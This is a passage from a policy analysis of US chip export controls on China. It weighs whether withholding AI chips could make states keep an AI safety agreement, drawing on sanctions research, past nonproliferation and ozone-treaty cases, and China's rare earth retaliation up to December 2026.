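Rented computing is also the part of China's supply that Washington could most easily withdraw and restore, because the chips stay in other countries and their operators need American approval for their next purchase. If the United States wanted to make computing power conditional on AI safety rules, it could start by adding a safety condition to the new data-centre licences. They currently have none, and China will lose much of this access however carefully its companies behave.

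### Why Chinese models are only months behind

Chinese companies have stayed surprisingly close to the leading American ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed models. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the leading closed ones American, so this is a rough measure of the gap between the countries.

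Four months is a much shorter delay than one would expect from the difference in computing power. If the computing needed for a given ability falls between threefold and tenfold each year, a company with a tenth of its rival's computing power should be one to two years behind. A company only four months behind should have between half and two-thirds of its rival's computing power.

Part of the explanation is that a country's total computing power is a poor guide to how much goes into training any one model. American companies use much of theirs to serve customers and try out new ideas, and a Chinese company can catch up on the final training run by concentrating its chips there. It can also save work by copying methods from published research or by training on an American model's answers. The comparison may also make Chinese models look closer to American ones than they are, because developers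 can prepare a model for well-known tests and American companies often have unreleased models that are better than their public ones.

A chip shortage may therefore limit a country's use of AI more than its ability to develop a single good model. Lin's complaint about serving customers fits this explanation. The shortage will matter more as companies and armies come to run millions of AI agents at once, because each agent needs computing power for as long as it works. This is awkward for safety rules, because the purpose of a treaty would be to prevent a single dangerous training run, which the restrictions seem to delay least.

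Chatham House, a London think tank, argued in April 2026 that export controls alone will not stop Chinese progress in AI, partly because developers such as DeepSeek are efficient. That claim is hard to dispute, because after four years of controls Chinese companies are still releasing models close to the best in the world.

DeepSeek's efficiency is a weaker argument against the claim that controls slow China down. DeepSeek published many of its methods, and an American company with ten times the computing power can use them too. Efficiency helps a company that is behind reach today's level sooner, but it doesn't by itself help that company overtake a rival that uses the same methods on more chips. No one can observe what Chinese companies would have achieved with unlimited access to chips. Liang and Lin both said they needed more computing power, even though their teams were very good at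 saving it.

### The countries that make the restrictions work

Most of the goods that China lacks come from American allies, and those allies lose business by withholding them.

The Netherlands has the strongest position. It has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, which is the main reason SMIC struggles to make chips as good as TSMC's. But ASML sold China many of its older deep ultraviolet machines, and SMIC uses them to make Huawei's processors. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. The deep ultraviolet machines need spare parts and servicing, so the Dutch government could do more damage to China by stopping ASML from maintaining those already there, at a further cost to the company.

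Japan has required licences to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, and its companies make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that factories use to print circuits on silicon. The American controls of December 2024 cover South Korea's memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, and both also need American permission to equip their large factories in China.

Taiwan's case shows how much export controls depend on companies checking their customers. TSMC made Huawei's two million dies without knowing that the customers who ordered them were buying for Huawei. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own export control list in June 2025, too late to prevent most of the damage.

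The United States relies on allied governments even where American law could apply to their companies. Some of the December 2024 controls exempt companies from allied countries, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*. If an ally relaxed its own controls, the United States would have to either end the exemption and force the ally's companies to obey American law, or accept weaker restrictions on China.

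Countries that chips pass through make few of the goods, but their customs officers and data centre operators can see where the chips go. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require a permit for moving American AI chips through the country, including those only in transit, according to The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*. In November 2026 its trade minister said that data centres would also have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

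Malaysia wants a steady supply of American chips, which gives it a reason to enforce the rule, but Chinese customers pay for a large part of its new data centres. If it enforces the rule strictly, some of those data centres may stand half empty, and a neighbour that Washington has not yet listed could take the business. BIS's power to list more countries is meant to prevent such a shift, but BIS can use it only after noticing that the trade has moved.

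### Whether Beijing would pay for access

Chinese companies would pay a lot for better chips. In December 2025, Reuters reported that they had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, although Beijing had not yet decided whether to allow the imports.

The Chinese government, by contrast, discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025, and in January 2026 Reuters reported that customs officers had been told not to admit H200s. The few H200 orders that Bessent mentioned fit this policy. Nvidia's sales in China take business from Huawei, and the government seems willing to accept slower progress now to become independent later. Since it is turning down chips that it could buy, it is unlikely to accept limits on its AI programme in exchange for them.

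China might be more tempted by a promise of no new restrictions or by access to Blackwell chips. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that it is very important for China to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". Beijing may therefore care more about such a promise than about permission to buy another chip. Blackwell chips are far better than anything Huawei makes, but President Trump suggested in November that the United States could allow their sale in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. If Chinese leaders believe him, they have less reason to give anything up for the chips now.

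China would probably concede the most in exchange for chipmaking machines. McGuire told Congress that they account for 70 to 80 per cent of the capital cost of an advanced factory. The best ones would let China make its own chips for years, which makes them the worst reward for continuing compliance, because a state that already has the factory has little to fear from losing access to chips. Offering chips would give China a stronger reason to keep complying with an agreement, although it would be less tempted to sign one.

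### How long the shortage will last

The value of American chips to China depends on how many it can make itself. If China can make the equivalent of 480,000 H200s a year, as Huawei's plan for 2026 implies, permission to import a million H200s would roughly triple its annual supply. If it could make the equivalent of three million, the same imports would increase its supply by only a third, and Beijing would give up much less for permission to buy them.

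Huawei has published a timetable for better chips. The Ascend 960, due at the end of 2027, should perform about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, for a TPP of 16,000. That would match the H200, which Nvidia began selling in 2024. The Ascend 970, due a year later, would have a TPP of 32,000, a little below the B200's 36,000. If Huawei keeps to these dates, which is far from certain, offering China the H200 will be a weak incentive by 2028, and Huawei will have a chip about as fast as Nvidia's Blackwells around the time Trump has suggested selling them.

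Matching one chip is easier than making millions of them. SMIC lacks extreme ultraviolet machines, so it has to print the finest circuits in several steps, and each extra step takes time and spoils some of the chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of such a machine, which could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML needed many years to go from its first prototypes to reliable mass production, so even 2030 may be too early for large numbers.

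Nvidia will also keep improving its chips, so the gap between the best American and Chinese chips could stay as wide as it is now. If it does, a Chinese company trying to build the world's best model would still want American chips in 2030. But the Chinese government would decide whether to sign and keep an AI agreement, and Chinese chips may give it enough computing power for its armed forces and economy some years before then.

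## Whether sanctions have made states keep security agreements

Beijing is turning down H200s that it could buy, so threatening to withhold them would have little effect now. Whether a stronger threat could work depends on how governments behave when they risk losing something they want. There are many cases to study, since about 600 sanctions programmes were in force in 2023, three times as many as ten years earlier, according to a review quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Trade Sanctions* (2025). Few of them concerned an agreement about a dangerous technology, so the most useful evidence comes from a handful of cases that resemble an AI agreement in some way.

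### How often sanctions work

The best-known count is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), which covers 174 cases between 1914 and 2000, some of which it divides to make 204 episodes in total. It scores each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the sender (the state imposing the sanctions) got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. An episode counts as a success if the two scores multiply to 9 or more, which requires at least a 3 on both. Sanctions can therefore count as successful when they helped only modestly and the sender only partly achieved its goal. By this standard, sanctions succeeded in 34 per cent of the episodes.

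| What the sender wanted | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A modest change, such as the release of a prisoner | 22 of 43 | 51% |
| A change of government or move to democracy | 25 of 80 | 31% |
| An end to a minor military adventure | 4 of 19 | 21% |
| A weaker enemy military | 9 of 29 | 31% |
| Another major change, such as giving up territory | 10 of 33 | 30% |

Whether a demand is modest depends on the government that faces it. An earlier edition gave nuclear non-proliferation as an example of a modest goal, which fits a country with little interest in nuclear weapons but not North Korea. Similarly, a limit on AI training might be a minor concession for Kenya but a major one for China.

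Sanctions worked in 46 per cent of episodes between friendly states but only 19 per cent of those between hostile ones, and most of the successes against hostile states also involved force or the threat of it. Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, suggests that a government expecting more conflict with the state imposing sanctions weighs their immediate cost against the risk that giving in could leave it weaker in the next dispute.

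Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reviewed the 40 successes that the 1990 edition had found in 115 cases and accepted only five. He argued that force or the threat of force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others, that the target had made no real concession in eight, and that six were ordinary commercial disputes. He could not settle the remaining three. Most of the five he accepted were over small matters. For instance, El Salvador agreed not to release three men convicted of murdering Americans.

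Pape's recount was likely to lower the success rate, because he looked for failures miscounted as successes, but not the reverse. Some of his classifications are also debatable. When Britain and France invaded Egypt in 1956 to regain control of the Suez Canal, the United States refused to help defend the pound until they agreed to leave. Pape attributes their retreat to a Soviet nuclear threat, but many historians think the danger to the pound mattered more. Kimberly Elliott, who helped compile the dataset, defended it in the same journal, and Pape replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

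Hufbauer and colleagues disagree with Pape partly because they ask whether sanctions contributed to a result, while he asks whether sanctions can achieve one without force. Pape's question matters more for an AI agreement, because neither the United States nor China could safely invade the other if sanctions failed.

### Threats that the sender never carries out

Both counts may miss the cases where sanctions work best. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, points out that a government that would rather give in than suffer sanctions has good reason to give in before they are imposed. Sanctions then fall mainly on governments that have already decided they can bear them.

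Suppose 100 governments consider breaking a rule, and 60 drop the idea because they fear sanctions. The other 40 go ahead, and 8 of them back down after sanctions begin. A researcher who studied only imposed sanctions would find a 20 per cent success rate, although sanctions or the fear of them changed the behaviour of 68 of the 100 governments.

*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014) covers 1,412 cases, including threats as well as imposed sanctions. The target gave in at least partly in 27 per cent of them. The rate rises to 56 per cent if negotiated settlements also count as successes and cases without a known outcome are left out.

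On the broader definition, senders got something in 262 of the 567 cases where they only made a threat (46 per cent) and in 314 of the 845 where they imposed sanctions (37 per cent). Threats succeeded somewhat more often, but most successes came after sanctions had begun, contrary to Drezner's theory. Nearly half the cases are trade disputes, and another 71 come from a single American campaign to get other countries to exempt American citizens from the International Criminal Court. Drezner's own statistics cover economic and regulatory demands, so this evidence is of little help in judging whether a threat can stop a weapons programme.

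Selection can also make threats look more effective than they are, because a state that never wanted to break a rule looks the same as one that kept it for fear of sanctions.

### Why South Korea and Taiwan gave up the bomb

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, finds that since the late 1970s American sanctions have deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes but have not stopped programmes already under way. By the late 1970s, Congress had passed laws requiring cuts in aid to countries that pursued certain nuclear technology, which made the threat of sanctions believable. Nearly a dozen countries began work on a bomb between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since, according to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*. Countries that depended more on the United States were more likely to refrain from starting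 a programme.

South Korea had agreed to buy a French plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. In 1975 the United States and Canada demanded that it cancel the deal. The United States held up financing for a nuclear power reactor and hinted that its wider relationship with South Korea was at risk, while Canada could withhold a reactor of its own. South Korea, which relied on American troops to deter an invasion from the North, cancelled the purchase in January 1976.

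Taiwan depended on the United States just as heavily, and in 1976 it promised to stop similar work. Hufbauer, in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, credits the mere threat of sanctions with dissuading it, but Pape counts the case as a failure because Taiwan secretly carried on. Both are partly right, because Taiwan's dependence made it give in whenever it was caught but did not stop it from cheating in between. In 1988 the deputy head of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States, which then made Taiwan shut down the research reactor at the centre of the programme.

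The United States eased its pressure on Pakistan's nuclear program when other goals mattered more. It cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's uranium enrichment, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan it needed Pakistan's help, and in 1981 it offered a new aid package worth $3.2 billion. By the time the United States cut off aid again in 1990, Pakistan was able to build a bomb, and it tested several in 1998, just after India did. The United States imposed sanctions on both countries, but Congress soon began to weaken them to protect farm exports, and most ended in 2001.

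In a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, reviewers of Miller's later book found his claims about American sanctions convincing. But the United States was threatening South Korea and Taiwan with the loss of its protection as well as trade. That protection gave them less need for nuclear weapons and much more to lose by building them. The United States has no comparable protection to withdraw from China.

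### North Korea and Iran

In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production under inspection in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze held for eight years, though the reactors fell far behind schedule. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, another route to a bomb, and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

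After North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, the United Nations demanded that it give up its weapons and imposed sanctions. These became extremely severe in 2016 and 2017, banning North Korean exports of coal, textiles and seafood, and in 2018 the country's official exports fell by nearly 90%. In 2019 Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle his main nuclear site if the most damaging sanctions were lifted. President Trump wanted more, and they reached no deal.

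North Korea has kept its weapons because its leaders believe they would not survive without them. North Korea also depends on China, which never wanted it to collapse. The United States had little left to withhold, because its trade embargo was already decades old. In 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

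In 2015 Iran agreed to strict nuclear limits, including giving up about 98 per cent of its enriched uranium and removing two-thirds of its centrifuges. From 2012 the European Union had refused to buy its oil, and American secondary sanctions had driven away many other customers, cutting its oil exports roughly in half. The United States had also dropped its demand that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether, and accepted a small programme under inspection. Hufbauer had graded the sanctions a "marginal failure" in 2014, so judgements of sanctions made before talks are over may be wrong.

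The agreement also prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions. If any of its main parties complained of a serious breach, the UN Security Council had 30 days to vote on continuing sanctions relief. If a permanent member vetoed the continuation, the old sanctions would return automatically. A similar rule in an AI treaty would stop an accused superpower from vetoing penalties against itself, though other states would still have to carry them out.

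The rule for restoring UN sanctions restrained Iran but not the United States. When Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018, European governments objected, but their companies left Iran rather than risk losing access to the American market. Iran stayed within the agreement's limits for about another year and then gradually exceeded them. By June 2025 it had over 400 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month, and in September Britain, France and Germany used the agreement's 30-day procedure to restore the UN sanctions, which Russia and China refused to recognise. American and Israeli forces attacked Iran again in February 2026. Iran had complied for longer than the United States, so the agreement failed because the sanctions relief did not last, not because the pressure on Iran was too weak.

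### The ozone treaty's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with a danger that every country shared, but it also used trade restrictions. Its drafters feared that countries outside the treaty would keep making CFCs and take over the business that members gave up. Members therefore had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them by 1993. Later, they also had to ban imports of non-members' refrigerators, car air conditioners and other products containing CFCs.

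The ban grew stronger with every country that joined, because those still outside had fewer suppliers and customers left. The treaty could not take effect until states using at least two-thirds of the world's controlled chemicals had ratified it, so the group was large from the beginning and a country outside it lost most of its suppliers and customers. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992, at least partly to keep its markets. Every member of the United Nations now belongs, and the economist Scott Barrett considers the trade ban an important reason. Because nearly every country joined, members hardly ever had to apply the ban.

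China and India refused to join until the members agreed in 1990 to create a fund that would pay developing countries to change their factories, so the ban alone did not bring them in. Developing countries also got ten more years to comply.

The treaty also lets members trade with a non-member if they find that it follows the rules and reports its data. A similar rule could be useful for AI, because a government that did not want to join an American-led organisation could still gain access to chips by complying.

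The best evidence on compliance comes from Russia, which announced in 1995 that it could not meet the Montreal Protocol's deadline for ending CFC production. The protocol's other members restricted where Russia could export the chemicals and tied international funding to its progress. Russia closed its last CFC plants by the end of 2000 with the help of foreign money.

Compliance would be harder to secure for AI than for CFCs. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, so governments gave up a product, not a source of power. A government that stopped training larger models would have nothing comparable to use instead.

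### CoCom and denial without a demand

CoCom restricted the sale of advanced Western technology to the Soviet bloc from 1950 to 1994 without demanding anything in return. It granted more exceptions around the time the Soviet Union signed major arms control treaties in 1972, but compliance with the treaties did not end the controls. Pape calls such a policy a strategic embargo and leaves it out of his count of sanctions because it aims to hold back an enemy's military rather than influence its decisions.

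CoCom is therefore evidence of what denying technology can do, not of how to secure compliance. Soviet computers remained far behind Western ones, although central planning was much of the reason. The Soviet Union also stole or copied a lot of technology and sometimes bought it from companies that broke the rules. In the early 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary sold it large milling machines, fitted with Norwegian controls, that could shape quieter submarine propellers.

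The allies cooperated best when the list of banned goods was short and clearly military. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, by applying American law to foreign subsidiaries and to firms using American technology under licence. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told their companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan dropped the ban within five months. The foreign direct product rule works in a similar way, so America's allies may not always accept it.

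CoCom came closest to conditional access in its last years. In 1990 it offered Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia easier access to technology if they introduced controls to stop that technology from reaching others. Hungary did so, and CoCom took it off the list of restricted countries in 1992. But all three governments wanted to join the West anyway.

### Chips for Russia

The controls on Russia are the closest thing to a test of chip restrictions on a large power. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and more than 30 partners stopped selling it advanced chips and many ordinary ones, mainly to weaken its armed forces. Drezner notes in *Economic Sanctions as a Foreign Policy Tool* (EconoFact, 2024) that governments often use sanctions to limit what a state can do, even if they don't expect it to change course. The United States also demanded a change of course from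 Russia. Secretary of State Antony Blinken said in March 2022 that a Russian withdrawal would have to be, in effect, irreversible before sanctions ended.

Russia did not withdraw from Ukraine, and its army was still fighting more than three years later. Its chip imports fell sharply in the first months but recovered as traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates resold Western goods. Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics estimated that in 2023 Russia imported only about 10 per cent less of the equipment it needed most on the battlefield than before the invasion, though often at higher prices. *The Global Sanctions Data Base—Release 4* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) finds that Russia's overall trade with China, India and Turkey became cheaper, which may have offset some of the damage from Western sanctions.

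Secondary sanctions had more effect on the middlemen. In December 2023 the United States threatened to punish foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Several Chinese banks began refusing Russian payments, and Chinese exports of the most sensitive goods to Russia fell in early 2024.

Russia's experience with missile components is a poor guide to how controls affect the supply of AI chips. A missile needs a few dozen cheap, mass-produced components, while a large training run needs thousands of matching processors. Herman Gref, the head of Sberbank, one of Russia's main AI developers, said in 2023 that graphics processors were the hardest hardware to replace. The controls may therefore have hurt Russian AI more than missile production. But Russia was not a leader in AI before the war and lost many programmers when the war began, so it is unclear how much of its weakness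 in AI is due to a lack of chips.

Russia's leaders accepted heavy economic losses for a goal they considered vital. If Chinese leaders saw advanced AI the same way, even a serious shortage of chips might not persuade them to limit it.

### What the successes have in common

Sanctions seem more likely to make a state keep a security agreement when the state depends on the sender, the demand is limited, the suppliers stay united, and the state believes that compliance will bring relief.

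| Target | Dependent? | Limited demand? | United suppliers? | Believable relief? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1975–76 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Complied |
| Taiwan, 1976–88 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Complied when caught |
| States outside the ozone treaty | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Joined |
| Iran, 2012–18 | Partly | Yes, after 2013 | Yes | Yes, until 2018 | Complied |
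| North Korea since 2006 | No | No | No | No | Refused |
| Russia since 2022 | Partly | No | No | Doubtful | Refused |

Six cases can't show which condition matters most, partly because the conditions tend to occur together. A limited demand, for instance, makes it easier for suppliers to stay united.

The statistics give weak evidence that sanctions work better when the target depends on the sender. Successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3 per cent of its national income, twice as much as failed ones. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* cites a finding that threats of severe losses are far more effective than threats of milder ones, and argues that a sender already giving a country aid has more to threaten it with.

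The evidence that sanctions work better when suppliers act together is less consistent. Using a strict definition of success, Morgan and colleagues find that sanctions by several states succeed 51 per cent of the time, against 31 per cent for sanctions by one state. Hufbauer and colleagues find no difference on average, but when the demand was major, they find more cooperation among senders in the successes than in the failures. Help from another power can also make sanctions fail. When senders wanted a major policy change, the target had received such help in 35 per cent of the failures and 10 per cent of the successes.

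*Bystander on the Fence* (2026) models a related problem, in which the sender and the target of sanctions compete to win over a third country. The sender can impose mild sanctions alone, but when it seeks moderate ones, the target can outbid it for the third country's support. This is partly because the sender can easily fall back on mild sanctions, so its offer to the third country is not very credible. If Washington and Beijing competed for Malaysia's cooperation, a moderate tightening of chip controls could therefore fail even where a mild one had worked.

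Peez, writing for the Italian institute IAI, argues that states that want to use sanctions as leverage should also end them together, and warns that American and European cooperation on sanctions is declining steeply. A Chinese company that regained access to American chips but not to Dutch chipmaking machines would have received only part of the relief it was promised.

Whether a state complies also depends on how well others comply. Kaplow (2014) finds that past violations of the nuclear non-proliferation rules affect whether states follow them later. A few unpunished breaches early in an AI agreement could therefore weaken it beyond their direct effects.

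### A small country, the United States and China

A small country without its own chip industry meets the conditions best. It depends on foreign suppliers, and it would give up little by accepting a rule against giant training runs if it had no plans for one. As with the ozone treaty, the threat of sanctions might never need to be carried out. Taiwan's example suggests that inspectors would still be necessary, and Pakistan's example suggests that suppliers would have to keep enforcing the rule even when they needed the country's help with something else.

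The United States is a far less promising target, although Morgan and colleagues find that states threatened or sanctioned it more often than any other country, 103 times between 1945 and 2005. It has sometimes given in on trade. In 2003 President Bush removed tariffs on imported steel after the World Trade Organization ruled against them and the European Union prepared to tax $2.2 billion of American goods. Demands about security have been less successful. In 1973 Arab oil producers cut off supplies to change American policy towards Israel, but according to Pape they ended the embargo without getting what they wanted. No country today has the power over the United States that the United States had over Britain in 1956, when Britain needed American help to save its currency. America's allies might secure a small change in an American company's testing, but probably not a halt to a training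 run that the president considered vital.

China meets the conditions for successful sanctions only if the rules are light, such as an incident hotline. A strict limit on AI training would be a major demand on a rival with an authoritarian government and its own chip industry. Hufbauer and colleagues record no successful sanctions against a hostile state in their category "other major policy changes".

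The loss of chips also looks small compared with China's economy. At about $31,000 each, the two million H200s that Chinese companies reportedly ordered for 2026 would be worth some $62 billion, or about 0.3 per cent of China's annual output. The loss could be many times greater if AI becomes as important as supporters of chip denial expect. But Beijing would then also value its freedom to develop AI much more highly, so it would be giving up more by complying.

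The research on threats suggests that Washington might gain more by threatening new controls than from those China has lived with for four years. But a threat to something vital can provoke the target. Drezner's slides for an MIT talk, *What We Know and Don't Know About Economic Sanctions*, list Japan in 1941 as a warning about sanctioning great powers. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. When Washington cut off the supply and insisted that Japan withdraw its troops from China, the Japanese government decided to seize oilfields in Southeast Asia while it still had fuel, and attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering.

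## Whether China can retaliate, and whether Washington would lift controls for compliance

China can retaliate against chip controls by restricting exports of minerals that American factories depend on. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metallic elements, and makes 94 per cent of the permanent magnets used in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. Any plan to punish a breach of an AI agreement by stopping chip sales has to account for that retaliation. Beijing would also have to believe that Washington would resume sales once China complied, and American practice is mixed evidence that it would.

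### How China made Washington back down in 2025

In July 2023 China first responded to American and allied chip controls with mineral restrictions, announcing that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences. Many observers saw the move as retaliation. In December 2024, just after the Biden administration expanded its restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2025, after Trump announced worldwide tariffs, China restricted exports of seven rare earths. Ford had to close the Chicago factory that makes its Explorer because it ran out of magnets, according to a BBC report carried in Antena 3's *China produce 94% din magneții permanenți ai lumii*.

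The two governments had calmed that dispute by the summer. On 29 September, BIS issued its affiliates rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies owned by half or more by listed parties. Suppliers now had to check a buyer's owners as well as its name. If Huawei held 60 per cent of a design firm, for example, a supplier would need a licence to sell to that firm, just as it would to sell to Huawei.

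Negotiators had met in Madrid only two weeks earlier, and Beijing regarded the rule as a hostile act during a truce. On 9 October it announced much wider controls of its own:

- Exporters would need licences for five more rare earths.
- Companies anywhere in the world would need a Chinese licence to sell certain goods, such as magnets, if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value.
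- Officials would decide case by case on sales for advanced chipmaking and for AI research with possible military uses.

The licence requirement for foreign goods works much like the American foreign direct product rule. The BBC traces this kind of control to measures the United States took against the Soviet Union in the 1950s.

Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff and new controls on software. Bessent and He Lifeng held emergency talks in Malaysia, and on 30 October Trump and Xi agreed a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea. Its main terms were:

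| United States | China |
|---|---|
| Suspended the affiliates rule | Suspended the October rare earth controls |
| Halved a 20 per cent tariff imposed over fentanyl | Promised to restrict exports of chemicals used to make fentanyl |
| Kept a further 24 per cent tariff on hold | Kept its own 24 per cent tariff on hold |
| Suspended port fees on Chinese ships | Suspended port fees on ships linked to the United States |
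| | Suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony |
| | Promised easier licences for minerals and large purchases of soybeans |

China's controls helped pressure Washington to back down, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). But Beijing won only the suspension of the newest American rule. The older controls on chips and chipmaking machines remained, as did China's licence requirements of April 2025. Retaliation can apparently stop Washington from tightening its restrictions, but it has not yet forced it to lift the main ones.

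### The truce as it stands in December 2026

The truce was due to end on 10 November 2026, but on 23 September Bessent announced an extension to 10 January 2027, according to ChinaTechNews in *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). He said China was buying the soybeans it had promised but not enough other farm goods. Six weeks later, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, told He Lifeng that Beijing must immediately keep its commitments, particularly on rare earths, according to AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026).

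After BIS announced the remote access rule on 16 November, China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The rule hurts Chinese companies. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*.

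Yet Beijing has been much more restrained than in October 2025. On 24 November it extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that this did not end China's controls, since the general licence requirements and a ban on sales to American military users remain. Beijing may also see no need to retaliate yet. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), from the German investment site Aktiencheck, reports that if Beijing lets the truce lapse on 10 January, its October controls will return, along with the 24 per cent tariff, the port fees and sanctions on some American companies.

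Both governments have since added pressure. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, citing excess manufacturing capacity. On 30 November China said exporters of some advanced robots would need licences from 29 December. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) describes this as retaliation for American restrictions on robots in July, so it is probably not the countermeasure that the ministry threatened over chips. Chinese companies shipped 97 per cent of the world's humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, but few factories use them yet, so foreign buyers need them less than they need magnets. The controls could also hurt China's industry. Unitree, one of its main robot makers, earns over 40 per cent of its revenue abroad, according to The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain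 robots and related technology* (2026).

Trump and Xi plan to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than four weeks before the truce ends.

### How long the mineral leverage will last

After the Busan meeting, Bessent told the Financial Times that China's leverage over the United States would last 12 to 24 months at most, according to Euro2day. He thought Beijing had made a real mistake by warning everyone of the danger. The first 12 months ended in October 2026, and in early November he was still pressing China to deliver rare earths.

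Trump said in November that the United States would "catch them" within ten months, or by around September 2027. Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) says this is too optimistic and that China will probably dominate the supply chain until at least 2030.

These forecasts are about different things. The United States could escape the threat long before it matched Chinese production, because it only has to meet its essential needs. Its defence industry uses few magnets compared with its carmakers, and from 1 January 2027 American defence companies will no longer be allowed to buy magnets from China.

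Japan's experience suggests that complete independence takes longer than Bessent expected. China held up rare earth shipments to Japan in 2010 during a dispute over a fishing boat. The Japanese government then paid for new supplies, mainly from Australia, but more than ten years later Japan still bought around 60 per cent of its rare earths from China, down from about 90 per cent. The American producer MP Materials, which has the Pentagon's backing, does not plan to open its large new magnet factory until 2028. China's leverage will therefore probably shrink gradually towards the end of the decade. Replacing Chinese gallium may take even longer, since China makes 99 per cent of the world's low-purity supply.

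China may also have far more of its own advanced chips by then. If it solves its chip shortage first, Washington will have little to threaten it with, while American carmakers will still need Chinese magnets. If the United States finds other sources of minerals first, it could withhold chips at much less risk. Neither government can know which will happen first, so an agreement meant to last ten years should not depend on today's balance of leverage.

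### Retaliation and the size of a breach

Suppose stopping chip sales after a breach costs the United States 5 in lost business, and China's retaliation costs it another 15. Washington would then punish a breach only if it thought doing so was worth more than 20. It would probably act against a forbidden training run but overlook a late incident report, and Chinese officials could work this out in advance. China's mineral leverage therefore deters the United States from punishing small breaches more than large ones. Smaller penalties might help, because China could hardly justify cutting off minerals to every American carmaker over a month's delay to one shipment of chips.

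The same leverage could help an agreement by giving China something to withhold if the United States broke the rules, which the designs for conditional access do not provide. The Busan truce already works roughly this way. No court enforces it, but each government holds back its restrictions as long as the other does, and the truce has lasted more than a year despite constant complaints.

AI rules would be harder to maintain on this basis, because a secret training run might stay hidden until after it had finished, whereas American companies notice within weeks if rare earths fail to arrive. Even with rare earths, where both sides can count the shipments, they disagree about whether China is keeping its promise.

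### Pressure on companies

China can also make it harder for companies to obey American controls. On 30 November three US agencies warned businesses about six recent Chinese decrees, in a statement reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Risk to Businesses in China* (2026). One, Decree 835, could expose a company to penalties, lawsuits or the seizure of its assets for complying with American export controls or sanctions. Another could let Chinese firms use foreign chip designs without their owners' consent.

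Beijing has so far used Decree 835 to forbid cooperation with European Union investigations. One concerned subsidies to Nuctech, a security scanner maker, according to Daily Sabah's *US issues new advisory, saying China 'riskier' for American firms*. The American statement cites no case in which a company suffered for obeying chip controls. China's commerce ministry replied that the decrees target no particular country and accused Washington of double standards, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

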